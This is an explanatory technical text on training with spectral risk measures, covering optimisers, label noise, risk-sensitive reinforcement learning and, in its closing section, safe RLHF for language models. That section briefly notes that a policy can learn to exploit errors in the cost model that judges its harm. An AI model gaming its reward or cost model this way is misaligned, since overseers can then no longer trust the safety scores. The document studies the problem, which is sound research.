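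For the five targets and φ(p) = 2p, a batch of two gives weights of 0.25 and 0.75 to its smaller and larger loss. Averaging over all ten possible pairs gives the five ranks weights of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, a flatter set than the intended 0.04 to 0.36. The prediction on which training settles depends on the batch size:

| Batch size | Prediction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 5.33 |
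| 4 | 5.50 |
| 5 | 5.60 |

More steps do not help, since the method is converging to the minimum of a different function. Mehta and colleagues bound the resulting excess in the true objective by

2·C·B·(n − m)/n,

where m is the batch size, B is the largest possible gap between the highest and lowest loss, and C is the greatest distance between φ and 1. C is 1 for φ(p) = 2p, about 4 for the exponential spectrum with k = 5, and 99 for CVaR at 99%.

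This bound can be much too pessimistic. With 20,000 examples, going from a batch of one to a batch of 64 lowers the bound by only 0.3%. But for φ(p) = 2p and a large dataset, training on batches of m examples minimises a mixture with weight 1 − 1/m on the intended spectrum and 1/m on the plain average, so a batch of 64 comes close to the intended objective. The approximation is worse for extreme spectra. Under CVaR at 99%, a batch of 64 puts all its weight on its largest loss. That loss belongs to the worst 1% of all cases only 47% of the time, so more than half of the steps use an example that should have no weight.

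One remedy is to estimate an example's rank from separate data. Holland and Haress (2021), in *Spectral risk-based learning using unbounded losses*, draw an extra sample at each step, use it to estimate the distribution function F of the current losses, and weight one fresh example by φ(F(loss)). If each estimate uses 100 examples, a dataset of 10,000 allows only 99 steps. Their basic method uses loss values instead of gradients, and halving its guaranteed error takes about 256 times as much data. They propose a faster version that also uses gradients.

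### Re-sorting at intervals

The ranks change slowly once the model is close to its optimum, so it is wasteful to compute them afresh at every step. The method of Mehta and colleagues, called LSVRG, sorts all the losses at regular intervals and keeps the resulting weights until the next sort. At each sort it also stores the current parameters θ̄ and the full weighted gradient ḡ. Between sorts, each step picks one example i at random and moves against

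nλᵢ[∇ℓᵢ(θ) − ∇ℓᵢ(θ̄)] + ḡ,

where λᵢ is the example's current weight. Averaged over the choice of i, the terms at θ̄ cancel and leave the exact weighted gradient at θ.

The correction also makes single steps far less noisy. Suppose the method has stored θ̄ = 4 and ḡ = −3.2 for the five targets, and θ is now 4.32, where the exact gradient is −2.56. A step that used only nλᵢ∇ℓᵢ(θ) would range from −34.8 to 12.1, depending on the example. With the correction, the range is −3.07 to −2.05.

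LSVRG can fail when losses are tied at the optimum. For the targets 0 and 14 again, but with CVaR at 50%, all the weight goes on the larger loss, and the best prediction is 7, where the two losses are equal. If θ starts below 7, the first sort puts all the weight on the target 14. If each interval between sorts is long enough to reach the minimum for its weights, θ moves to 14. The next sort then puts all the weight on the target 0, so θ moves to 0, and the cycle repeats forever.

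Mehta and colleagues therefore proved convergence for a smoothed version, in which a penalty keeps the weights closer to equal. The distance to its optimum halves, on average, after a fixed number of steps. But the proof requires so much smoothing that its error bound for the original objective never falls below about G²·Var(φ(U))/μ, where G bounds the gradients and μ is the strength of the penalty on large parameters. The variance of φ(U) is 0.33 for φ(p) = 2p and 19 for CVaR at 95%.

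In their experiments, smoothing made little difference. They fitted linear models to one simulated dataset and three real ones, on the resistance of yachts, the cooling load of buildings and the strength of concrete. Without smoothing, LSVRG converged quickly for the exponential spectrum with k = 1 and for the worst of two draws, and often did much better than using ordinary batches of 64. For CVaR at 50% it was no faster than using those batches, and the order of the losses was still changing after 64 rounds of sorting.

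### Guarantees for the original objective

*SOREL* (Ge and Jiang, 2024) removes the need for smoothing by limiting how far the weights can move at each update. It alternates between choosing the weights that maximise the weighted sum of the current losses, minus a penalty for departing from the previous weights, and improving the model's parameters for those weights.

In the example with two targets, suppose θ is 14 and all the weight is on the target 14. With a suitable penalty, the weight on that target falls to 0.51 instead of 0, and the best prediction for these weights is 7.14. After the next update, the weight is 0.5002 and the prediction is 7.003.

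The expected squared distance between SOREL's solution and the true optimum shrinks in proportion to 1/K² after K updates of the weights. This rate matches, up to a logarithmic factor, the known limit for methods that use the whole dataset at every step. The guarantee requires smooth convex losses and a strongly convex penalty, such as the sum of squared parameters, so it does not cover training a whole neural network.

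Ge and Jiang tested SOREL on linear regression with five datasets, using CVaR, exponential and worst-of-r spectra. SOREL reached the optimum in every setting, whereas unsmoothed LSVRG and Prospect, a 2023 method by Mehta's group, often did not. SOREL was also faster in most cases. On data from a power plant, Prospect needed fewer examples than SOREL but much more time, because it adjusts the whole list of weights at every step.

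Neither guarantee covers the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the parameters, which is not strongly convex. People use this penalty to obtain a sparse model, one that ignores most of its input features. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this case in *A Semismooth Newton Augmented Lagrangian Method for Sparse Spectral Risk Optimization*. Newton's method uses the curvature of an objective as well as its slope, and "semismooth" versions extend it to functions with kinks. Each Newton step in their method needs only the features currently in use, so the steps take little computation when the solution is sparse. The method converges to an exact optimum for convex losses that never fall as the model's score gets worse, under a regularity condition that always holds for the hinge loss used in support vector machines.

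The tests compared it with ADMM, an older method that splits the problem into simpler parts. The largest simulated problem had 2,250 examples and 45,000 features. The Newton method finished every simulated problem within 100 seconds, while ADMM took over 1,000 seconds on the hardest. These are the times on three real datasets for logistic loss, CVaR at 85% and the strongest penalty tested:

| Dataset | Examples | Features | Newton method | ADMM | Features kept |
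|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dexter | 300 | 20,000 | 1.74 s | 14.0 s | 36 |
| LiverC | 76 | 36,547 | 1.43 s | 68.1 s | 17 |
| BreastC | 151 | 54,675 | 4.37 s | 245.4 s | 36 |

With weaker penalties, the Newton method was about 6 to 27 times faster. The tests also included an exponential spectrum with k = 0.1 and a worst-of-r spectrum with r = 1.05, but both are almost flat, with a highest weight of about 1.05. CVaR was the only spectrum tested that differed much from ERM. The Newton method processes all the examples at every step, so these results do not apply to datasets with millions of examples.

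### The iWildCam experiment

A fast optimiser is useful only if the objective produces a better model. In 2022 Mehta and colleagues tested this on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs in which camera angles, backgrounds and the frequency of each animal vary between sites. They used 20,000 images to retrain only the last layer of an existing neural network to identify the animal, which makes the problem convex. LSVRG had to sort more often than on the small datasets, every 100 steps instead of once per 20,000. Training with ordinary batches of 64 failed to converge.

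They then compared each quantile of the loss on test images with the same quantile under ERM. The median was about the same for all the models. Above the median, ERM's losses could be much higher. CVaR had lower losses than ERM only above roughly the 95th percentile and generally did worse elsewhere, as expected, since its spectrum gives no weight to cases below its threshold. The exponential and worst-of-r spectra did better than ERM over most of the distribution.

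The loss in this experiment was the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct animal, so a very high loss means a confident mistake. Spectral training made such mistakes less severe, but the models did not necessarily make fewer mistakes. A stronger penalty on large parameters can also make a model less confident, so it might provide some of the same gain without changing the objective. The result is best treated as an early demonstration because it comes from one dataset and one kind of image feature.

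### Average performance

The ERM solution has the lowest average loss on the training data of any model in its class, so spectral training can only raise that average or leave it unchanged. The increase is limited because the average loss of the spectral solution is at most its spectral risk, which is at most the spectral risk of the ERM solution. For the five targets, these three values are 28.56, 40.24 and 42.8.

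Minimising a spectral risk can also improve the average on new data, but users have to check this on held-out examples for their own problem. The iWildCam models with exponential and worst-of-r spectra had lower test losses than ERM at most levels. Holland and Haress report that their faster method also made fewer classification errors than ERM on several benchmark datasets, although they did not design it to.

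### Zero-one error

Many classifiers are judged only by how often they are wrong, which means using zero-one loss: 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. If a classifier has an error rate of e, its worst fraction e of cases all have a loss of 1, and its spectral risk is g(e), the total weight of φ on the levels above 1 − e. Because g(e) never falls as e rises, a spectral measure of zero-one loss ranks classifiers in the same order as their error rates, except that it can create ties. For example, error rates of 5% and 8% give risks of 0.5 and 0.8 under CVaR at 90%, but both give a risk of 1 under CVaR at 95%.

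Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved the same in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* for a related family of objectives, which take the worst case over all reweightings within a fixed statistical distance of the original data. As long as a classifier's worst-case risk is below 1, lowering that risk is equivalent to lowering the ordinary error rate.

Training normally uses a smoother loss, such as the logistic loss, because zero-one loss gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Hu and colleagues show that the problem remains. At the trained model, each example has a weight that rises with its loss. Multiplying the slope of the loss by that weight gives a steeper loss, and ERM with this steeper loss can converge to the same model. The argument also applies to spectral weights, except when losses are tied. For the usual classification losses, a sufficiently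 flexible model then predicts the most probable class for each input, as it would under ERM. The steeper loss also makes the model more sensitive to outliers, so Hu and colleagues conclude that this kind of reweighting does more harm than good in classification.

The conclusion is weaker for a model that is too simple to predict the most probable class everywhere. Such a model must make errors somewhere, and changing the loss can change where they occur, which may be why Holland and Haress found a difference. In regression, people usually train and test with the same loss, so spectral training does improve the quantity they care about.

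The objection also no longer holds if the user applies the spectrum to group error rates instead of individual cases. Under CVaR at 90%, a classifier that errs on 5% of cases in each of ten equal groups then beats one that errs on 40% of cases in one group and none in the others, although the second has the lower overall error rate, 4%.

### Models that fit every example

A large neural network can often fit its training data perfectly. Every training loss is then zero, and so is every spectral risk. The spectrum's weights no longer affect the solution because there are no larger losses for them to emphasise.

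A penalty on large parameters restores the weights' influence on a model that could otherwise fit every example. If the model for the five targets has a separate parameter for each example and no penalty, both ERM and the spectral risk with φ(p) = 2p lead it to predict the target 14 exactly. With a penalty of 0.2 times the sum of squared parameters, ERM predicts half of each target and has a largest loss of 49. Under the same penalty, the spectral risk raises the prediction for the target 14 from 7 to 9 and reduces the largest loss to 25. Stopping the training early, or retraining only the last layer as in the iWildCam experiment, can also keep some losses above zero, so that the weights still affect the fit.

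Even when some training losses remain, the largest losses may be much higher on new data than on the training data. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2026) explains why standard results about this gap do not directly apply to CVaR. Those results assume a fixed loss for each example, but CVaR's threshold depends on the whole sample, so it may differ on the validation data.

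Their analysis starts with n pairs of examples and tosses a coin to decide which member of each pair goes into the training set. Let I be the amount of information that the trained model's predictions reveal about the coin tosses. Replacing one example can change the CVaR of n losses between 0 and 1 by at most 1/((1 − β)n), and their stability theorem then limits the expected gap between validation and training CVaR to

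√(2I/n) / (1 − β).

At β = 0.95, this is 20 times the corresponding limit for the average. If a model memorises its training set so thoroughly that its predictions reveal every toss, I is n·ln 2 and even the limit for the average exceeds 1, which is uninformative because losses between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1. A training CVaR of zero is therefore little evidence of a safe tail, and the model's owner needs enough held-out examples to measure the tail.

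### Mislabelled examples

An example with a wrong label usually has a high loss under a good model, so spectral training gives it extra weight. Suppose 1% of the labels are wrong and these examples have the highest losses. They get 4.9% of the total weight under the exponential spectrum with k = 5, 20% under CVaR at 95%, and all of it under CVaR at 99%, where the model would learn only from the mislabelled examples.

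The same problem arises in regression. If the target 14 is a typing error for 1.4, the error moves ERM's prediction from 1.48 to 4, and the prediction with φ(p) = 2p from 1.5 to 5.6. Hu and colleagues warn that anyone using worst-case reweighting for regression needs to make sure their data contain no outliers.

A spectrum with a moderate highest weight limits the damage from wrong labels, and sorting the losses produces a list of suspicious examples to check. Holland and Haress split the data, train several candidate models, and choose among them using an estimate of spectral risk that is less sensitive to extreme losses. This makes the final choice more reliable but does not correct the labels each candidate learned from. A high loss may also come from a correctly labelled photograph of a rare animal, which users of spectral training usually want to count.

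If the highest losses come mostly from errors in the data, it makes sense to reverse the weights, so that the smallest loss gets the largest weight. Reversing the same five weights changes the prediction for the mistyped data from 5.6 to 2.32. Mehta and colleagues tried falling weights for clustering, which sorts unlabelled data into groups. They mixed 2,000 handwritten images of the digits 1 and 3 with 1,000 images of other digits and asked for two clusters. On new images of 1 and 3, equal weights grouped 96.3% correctly. A spectrum that dropped the largest losses reached 97.3%, and one that fell smoothly reached 97.8%.

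These objectives are not spectral risk measures, because φ falls as the losses get worse. They are not subadditive or guaranteed to be convex, and they are unsuitable when the worst cases are real.

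## Choosing policies by spectral risk: reinforcement learning and language models

A predictive model's losses come from separate examples, whereas a trading program or a robot makes a series of decisions, each of which affects the situations that follow. Reinforcement learning trains such systems by trial and error to find a good *policy*, a rule that picks an action in every situation, or *state*. Running a policy once produces a random total cost C, the sum of the costs of all its steps. Many applications discount later costs, so that a cost t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, for some γ below 1.

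Most reinforcement learning minimises the expected total cost, or equivalently maximises the expected return (the total reward). A spectral measure can replace the expectation, but there is more than one way to apply it to a series of decisions.

### Once or at every step

Static risk applies the measure once, to the total: ρ(C). Nested risk, which the literature calls dynamic risk, starts from the last step and works backwards, replacing each later stage with its risk:

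ρ(c₀ + γρ(c₁ + γρ(c₂ + …))).

Many programs use neither static nor nested risk. In *distributional* reinforcement learning, the program estimates the whole distribution of the remaining cost for every action in every state. It can then easily pick, in each state, the action whose remaining cost has the lowest ρ. Lim and Malik, in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, show that with CVaR, choosing actions this way can converge to a policy that is optimal for neither static nor nested risk.

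A small example shows how. It reuses the losses of 5 and 8 from the coin toss that made people change their plans. A courier uses φ(p) = 2p and has two routes. The first is clear with probability 1/2, and the loss is then 0. If it is blocked, the courier can take a detour with a loss of 5 or a shortcut with a loss of 8 or 0, which are equally likely. The second route crosses two drawbridges in turn, each up with probability 1/2. The loss is 8.4 if both are up and 0 otherwise.

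| Policy | Static risk | Nested risk |
|---|---|---|
| First route, shortcut if blocked | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| First route, detour if blocked | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Second route | 3.675 | 4.725 |

Under the stepwise rule, a courier at the blocked road prefers the detour, because its cost of 5 is less than the shortcut's score of 6. At the start, the first route therefore costs either 0 or 5, which scores 3.75. The courier takes the second route because it scores 3.675, although it is not the best in either column. It is also a bad choice by any reasonable standard, since it costs 8.4 with the same probability that the first route with the shortcut costs 8.

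Nested risk gives consistent choices but can be extremely cautious. The thesis *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) explains that applying the risk measure repeatedly compounds the risk of poor outcomes at every step. Suppose each of ten independent steps costs 0 or 1 with equal probability. The static CVaR at 50% is 6.23, the average total in the worst half of cases. The nested CVaR at 50% is 10 because it counts only the worse result at each step, even though the probability of a total of 10 is only 1 in 1,024.

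The nested score also depends on the length of the time steps. *Distributional Deep Hedging* (2026), which trains trading policies that offset financial risks, notes that a nested objective's value changes with how often the trader rebalances, and it keeps the static objective. The entropic measure is an exception because its static and nested versions agree when there is no discounting. *Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) credits Kupper and Schachermayer with proving that the only other law-invariant convex measures with this property are the mean and the worst case, which are limits of the entropic measure.

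Nested risk is also hard to train for. According to *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (2026), the usual gradient for a coherent nested measure requires changing the probabilities of moving between states, which a program learning by trial and error does not control. The paper proposes a substitute gradient that does not require changing them.

### Turning static risk into an ordinary problem

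Static risk is difficult to handle because the best action can depend on everything that has happened so far. Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids this dependence by working backwards from state to state, but the result that Shapiro and Li report rules out that method for nearly all coherent measures. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for all monotone, law-invariant measures when the probabilities of moving between states are uncertain.

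Bäuerle and Glauner solve the problem for any bounded spectrum by adding two numbers to the state. Their method begins by writing the spectral risk as a minimum over cost functions. Let g be a convex function that never decreases, and define its conjugate as g\*(y) = the supremum over x of xy − g(x). By this definition, xy is at most g(x) + g\*(y) for every x and y. Setting x = q(p) and y = φ(p) and integrating over all levels gives

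ρ(C) ≤ E[g(C)] + ∫₀¹ g\*(φ(p)) dp.

The two sides are equal if the slope of g at each cost x is φ(F(x)), the weight that the spectrum gives to a cost of that rank. So ρ(C) is the minimum of the right-hand side over all such functions g. A best g is the mixture, over the levels of the spectrum's CVaRs, of the reserve formula for CVaR:

g(x) = ∫ [q(α) + (x − q(α))⁺/(1 − α)] μ(dα),

where μ holds the weights of the mixture. For this g the integral of the conjugate is zero, and ρ(C) is simply E[g(C)].

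If the courier takes the first route and the shortcut, the total is 0 with probability 3/4 and 8 with probability 1/4. F is 0.75 between 0 and 8, so g has slope 1.5 there and slope 2 above 8. The formula gives g(0) = 0.5 and g(8) = 12.5, so the average of g is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 12.5 = 3.5, which equals the static risk.

The search for the best policy is now a minimum over policies and functions together, and the order does not matter. For a fixed g, the task is to minimise E[g(C)], the expected disutility of the total. Since g is curved, an extra unit of cost matters more or less depending on the total it joins. The program therefore needs to know:

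- s, the discounted cost so far, which starts at 0;
- t, the current discount, which starts at 1.

After a step with cost c, s becomes s + tc and t becomes γt. If the state includes s and t, the problem is an ordinary one with a single cost, g(s), at the end. Because g stays the same, the program can work backwards from the end, and its plan remains optimal at every step.

*Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) likewise concludes that the best policy for a static measure needs no randomisation and depends on the past only through the current state and the accumulated cost. Without discounting, the policy does not need t. For CVaR, one extra number, the remaining reserve rescaled to the current step, is enough even with discounting.

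Bäuerle and Glauner prove that a best g exists, approximate it with piecewise linear functions, and bound the error in advance. They apply the method to an insurer that buys new reinsurance each period to reduce its cost of capital. If the premium depends only on the expected payout, the best contract in every period covers losses above a threshold.

### Alternating between the function and the policy

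A global search over functions is slow. Moghimi and Ku replace it with a loop:

1. Estimate the distribution of the total cost under the current policy.
2. Compute the best g for that distribution from the formula.
3. Train a new policy to minimise E[g(C)], and return to the first step.

Distributional reinforcement learning suits this loop because it already produces the estimate that the first two steps need. (Moghimi and Ku work with returns, so their functions are concave and they maximise.)

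No round can make the risk worse. By the inequality above, the new policy's risk is at most its own E[g(C)]. That is at most the old policy's E[g(C)], which equals the old policy's risk. Moghimi and Ku's theorem also bounds the error within a round. After k updates of the estimates, the policy's E[g(C)] is within φ(1)·γᵏ⁺¹·G of the best possible for that g, where G is the largest possible total.

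The theorem does not guarantee that the loop finds the policy with the lowest risk. The courier's problem shows how it can get stuck. Suppose the first policy is to take the first route and the detour. Its total is 0 or 5 with equal probability, so g has a slope of 1 up to 5 and 2 above. This table gives E[g(C)] for each policy, depending on which one the loop starts from:

| Policy | Start: first route and detour | Start: second route |
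|---|---|---|
| First route, shortcut | 4.00 | 3.525 |
| First route, detour | 3.75 | 4.275 |
| Second route | 4.20 | 3.675 |

In the first case, the detour is already the best policy for its own g, so the loop stops at a risk of 3.75. In the second case, the loop moves to the shortcut and reaches the minimum risk of 3.5. For CVaR, a program can avoid stopping at a suboptimal policy by trying every starting value of the single reserve. A general spectrum would need a search over every quantile in g, which Moghimi and Ku consider impractical.

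In July 2025, Moghimi and Ku extended the method to actor-critic algorithms, which train one network to choose actions and another to estimate their results. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they proved that the risk never rises from one round to the next and that its gradient comes arbitrarily close to zero. This doesn't guarantee a global minimum either, and none of these proofs applies to the large networks used in the experiments.

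### How the attitude to risk shifts

A policy with the lowest static risk applies different spectra in different states. Moghimi and Ku compute these spectra using a decomposition theorem by Pflug and Pichler. In their example, converted to losses, the risk measure puts weight 0.7 on CVaR at 60% and 0.3 on CVaR at 20%. The first step of the process leads to a worse state with probability 0.6 and to a better state with probability 0.4.

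The CVaR at level 60% covers the worst 40% of all totals. This group includes half of the cases that pass through the worse state and a quarter of those that pass through the better state, so the level becomes 50% in the worse state and 75% in the better one. Similarly, the 20% level becomes 13% in the worse state and 30% in the better one. The same rescaling of weights kept the plan consistent after the coin toss.

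The policy becomes more cautious after a lucky start because only a very bad finish can then put the total among the worst cases. In one simulated trading run under CVaR at 50%, the policy initially optimized for the worst 50% of outcomes. After a profitable first trade, it optimized for only the worst 17% of the remaining outcomes. Seven steps later, after the price had fallen sharply, it optimized for the worst 82%.

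Planning directly with these shifting levels, by adding the CVaR level to the state and working backwards, can miss the best policy for CVaR however finely the program divides the levels. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) shows this, although earlier papers had claimed otherwise. Moghimi and Ku therefore use the decomposition only to explain a finished policy.

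### Trading and landing

The first experiments compared the static method with QR-DQN, an ordinary distributional algorithm that maximises the mean, and with stepwise CVaR. They used two tasks: trading an asset whose price tends to return to a fixed level, and landing a simulated spacecraft in gusty wind. The scores are returns, so higher is better, and "worst fifth" means the average return in the worst 20% of runs.

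| Training objective | Trading, mean | Trading, worst fifth | Landing, mean | Landing, worst fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (QR-DQN) | 1.40 | −1.76 | 32.7 | −24.8 |
| Mean (static method) | 1.43 | −1.36 | 27.4 | −8.1 |
| CVaR at 80%, stepwise | 0.40 | −0.17 | 18.5 | −18.8 |
| CVaR at 80%, static | 0.56 | −0.21 | 22.3 | −13.5 |
| Half mean, half CVaR at 80% | 1.11 | −0.68 | 31.7 | −2.9 |
| Exponential, k = 4 | 0.84 | −0.37 | not tested | not tested |

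In trading, each objective improves the tail but lowers the mean. The stepwise rule did as well as the static method in the worst fifth of runs, within the spread across random seeds, but earned less on average. At the 50% level, it was meant to improve the average of the worst half of runs, but it did worse there than the static method, at 0.14 against 0.27. An older static method that handles only CVaR matched the new one, which suggests that getting stuck was not a serious problem here.

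The landing results are much noisier. The policy trained on CVaR did worse in the worst fifth of runs than the static method trained on the mean, and the mixture did best. But the standard deviations across seeds in that column range from about 15 to 32. The first two rows differ by almost 17 points even though they have the same objective, so a gap of 10 between two other rows is weak evidence of a difference between their objectives.

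### Does a positive weight on good outcomes help?

Because CVaR gives zero weight to losses below its threshold, training with it can also fail to reward useful skills. At 80%, g is flat for totals below the reserve, so a policy gets no credit for turning moderately good runs into excellent ones, even if the same skill would later have helped in bad runs. Researchers call this "blindness to success".

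The mean-CVaR mixture and the exponential spectrum both give every case some weight, so in principle neither ignores the best cases as CVaR does. But a strongly curved exponential spectrum nearly ignores them. Its weight on the best cases is only 0.07 at k = 4, and at k = 12, which Moghimi and Ku also tried, it is 0.00007.

The actor-critic experiments test the mixture more widely. The table compares TD3, a standard algorithm that maximises the mean, with a static version that uses the mixture. "Offline" tasks use TD3BC, a variant that learns from a fixed set of recorded data. Scores are averaged over five seeds, with 0 matching a random policy and 100 an expert one. The tail is the worst tenth of runs for the simulated HIV treatment and the worst fifth for the three simulated walking robots.

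| Task | Mean: ordinary | Mean: mixture | Tail: ordinary | Tail: mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 82.2 | 97.7 | 76.4 | 93.3 |
| Hopper | 100.1 | 101.2 | 95.3 | 99.1 |
| Walker2D | 82.3 | 97.2 | 67.0 | 93.6 |
| HIV treatment, offline | 71.8 | 76.0 | 37.3 | 43.7 |
| HalfCheetah, offline | 52.8 | 52.8 | 43.2 | 38.6 |
| Hopper, offline | 68.3 | 54.2 | 56.6 | 43.4 |
| Walker2D, offline | 86.3 | 88.7 | 69.8 | 81.9 |

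When the program could gather new experience, the mixture raised both scores on all three robots, although the gain on Hopper was small. The higher mean is surprising for a cautious objective, since no policy can have a higher mean than the policy that maximizes it. This suggests that the ordinary algorithm had not found that policy, and that weighting the bad runs helped training.

Results with recorded data were uneven, and on Hopper the mixture made both scores much worse. Moghimi and Ku suggest that the tail estimates, which rely on few samples, were too noisy. Weighting the worst cases more heavily would then give more influence to the least reliable estimates.

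They also trained portfolio policies on recorded trades in American shares, gold and cash, and tested them on the last fifth of a twenty-year price history. Scores are scaled so that the expert policy's average return is 100. As the mean's share of the objective fell from 1 to 0.2, the average test score fell from 99 to 85, the score in the worst fifth of three-month periods rose from 1 to 31, and the largest fall from a peak shrank from 24% to 15%. Pure CVaR scored 33 in the worst fifth, but with a standard deviation of 41 across seeds, compared with 16 for the mixture. Keeping some weight on the mean therefore made results more consistent across seeds, while the worst-fifth score was only slightly lower.

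The stepwise methods generally did worse. In HIV treatment with new experience, for example, the static mixture scored 100 on average and 54 in the tail, while the stepwise mixture scored 88 and 31. But the two used different algorithms, which may explain part of the gap. The trading task gave a cleaner comparison because both versions used TD3 with an exponential spectrum. Both produced suitably cautious policies, and the stepwise one again earned less on average.

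### Limiting harm from a language model

A language model is also a policy, since it chooses a response to a given prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce responses with a high predicted reward. Because the reward model scores whole responses, a spectral measure can treat each response as one decision, which avoids the conflict between static and stepwise risk.

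Reinforcement learning usually maximises the average reward. According to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), Chaudhary and colleagues introduced an alternative in 2024 that maximises the average reward over the worst share of responses. Safe RLHF instead separates helpfulness from harm. It trains a second model to predict how harmful a response is, and maximises the reward while keeping the expected value of this prediction below a limit.

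Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replace the limit on the expected cost with a condition on weighted quantiles. Let q_ref be the quantile function of the cost before this stage of training and q_new the one afterwards. They require

∫₀¹ φ(p)·(q_ref(p) − q_new(p))⁺ dp ≥ κ.

The left-hand side adds up the improvements at all levels where the new model is less harmful. If the new model is no worse at any level, its spectral cost is lower than the old model's by at least κ. Otherwise this reduction isn't guaranteed, because the formula ignores every level where the cost has risen. For example, with equal weights and κ = 10, a model that lowers the cost by 20 in the better half of cases and raises it by 30 in the worse half meets the requirement, even though its mean cost rises by 5. Chittepu and colleagues observe that such reversals typically shrink towards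 zero during training, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model with about three billion parameters, on BeaverTails, a collection of human judgements about helpfulness and harm. The baseline was Safe RLHF with a matching limit on the expected cost. In the table, a positive number in the third or fourth column means a lower cost than the baseline's. The fourth column uses each row's own weights without rescaling them to total one, so its rows cannot be compared with one another. The ranges are standard deviations over three seeds.

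| Weights | Safe responses | Gain in mean cost | Gain in weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF baseline | 93% | – | – |
| Uniform | 92% ± 5 | 7.9 ± 11.2 | 7.9 ± 11.2 |
| φ(p) = 2p | 94% ± 3 | −7.3 ± 7.6 | −0.5 ± 11.6 |
| Exponential, k = 3 | 96% ± 1 | 8.2 ± 11.0 | 22.2 ± 10.0 |
| CVaR at 90% | 97% ± 0 | −12.5 ± 2.8 | 56.6 ± 10.4 |

Before this training, 55% of the responses were safe, so most of the improvement came from having any limit on harm. Still, going from 93% to 97% safe responses cuts unsafe responses by more than half. The CVaR model had a worse mean cost than the baseline but a better tail, as expected from its spectrum. It also won fewer than half of its helpfulness comparisons with the baseline, while the exponential model was about as helpful as the baseline.

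Part of the difference from the baseline may come from the baseline's different reinforcement-learning algorithm rather than from the spectrum. The uniform version is a better control because it differs from the other rows only in its weights. CVaR gains five percentage points over the uniform version and the exponential spectrum gains four, but the uniform version's standard deviation is five points. Three seeds are too few to tell whether differences of that size are real.

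The same cost model was used to guide training and to classify responses as safe. A policy can learn to exploit such a model's errors, and a rising spectrum offers limited protection. If the model scores a harmful response as harmless, that response ranks low and gets little weight, or none under CVaR.

HarmBench, a set of prompts written to provoke harmful responses, gives a more independent check. None of the models had trained on it, and a different language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged which of two responses was less harmful. Against the baseline, the results were:

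| Weights | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 38% ± 7 | 22% ± 15 | 40% ± 8 |
| Exponential, k = 3 | 28% ± 6 | 52% ± 7 | 20% ± 2 |
| Power, φ(p) = 3p² | 30% ± 2 | 49% ± 1 | 21% ± 3 |
| CVaR at 90% | 29% ± 8 | 47% ± 2 | 25% ± 7 |

The exponential and power versions had win rates eight to ten percentage points above their loss rates, and the power version's margin varied little between seeds. CVaR's four-point margin is smaller than its spread between seeds. CVaR had the highest share of safe responses according to the cost model, but the milder spectra did better on unfamiliar prompts scored by a different judge.
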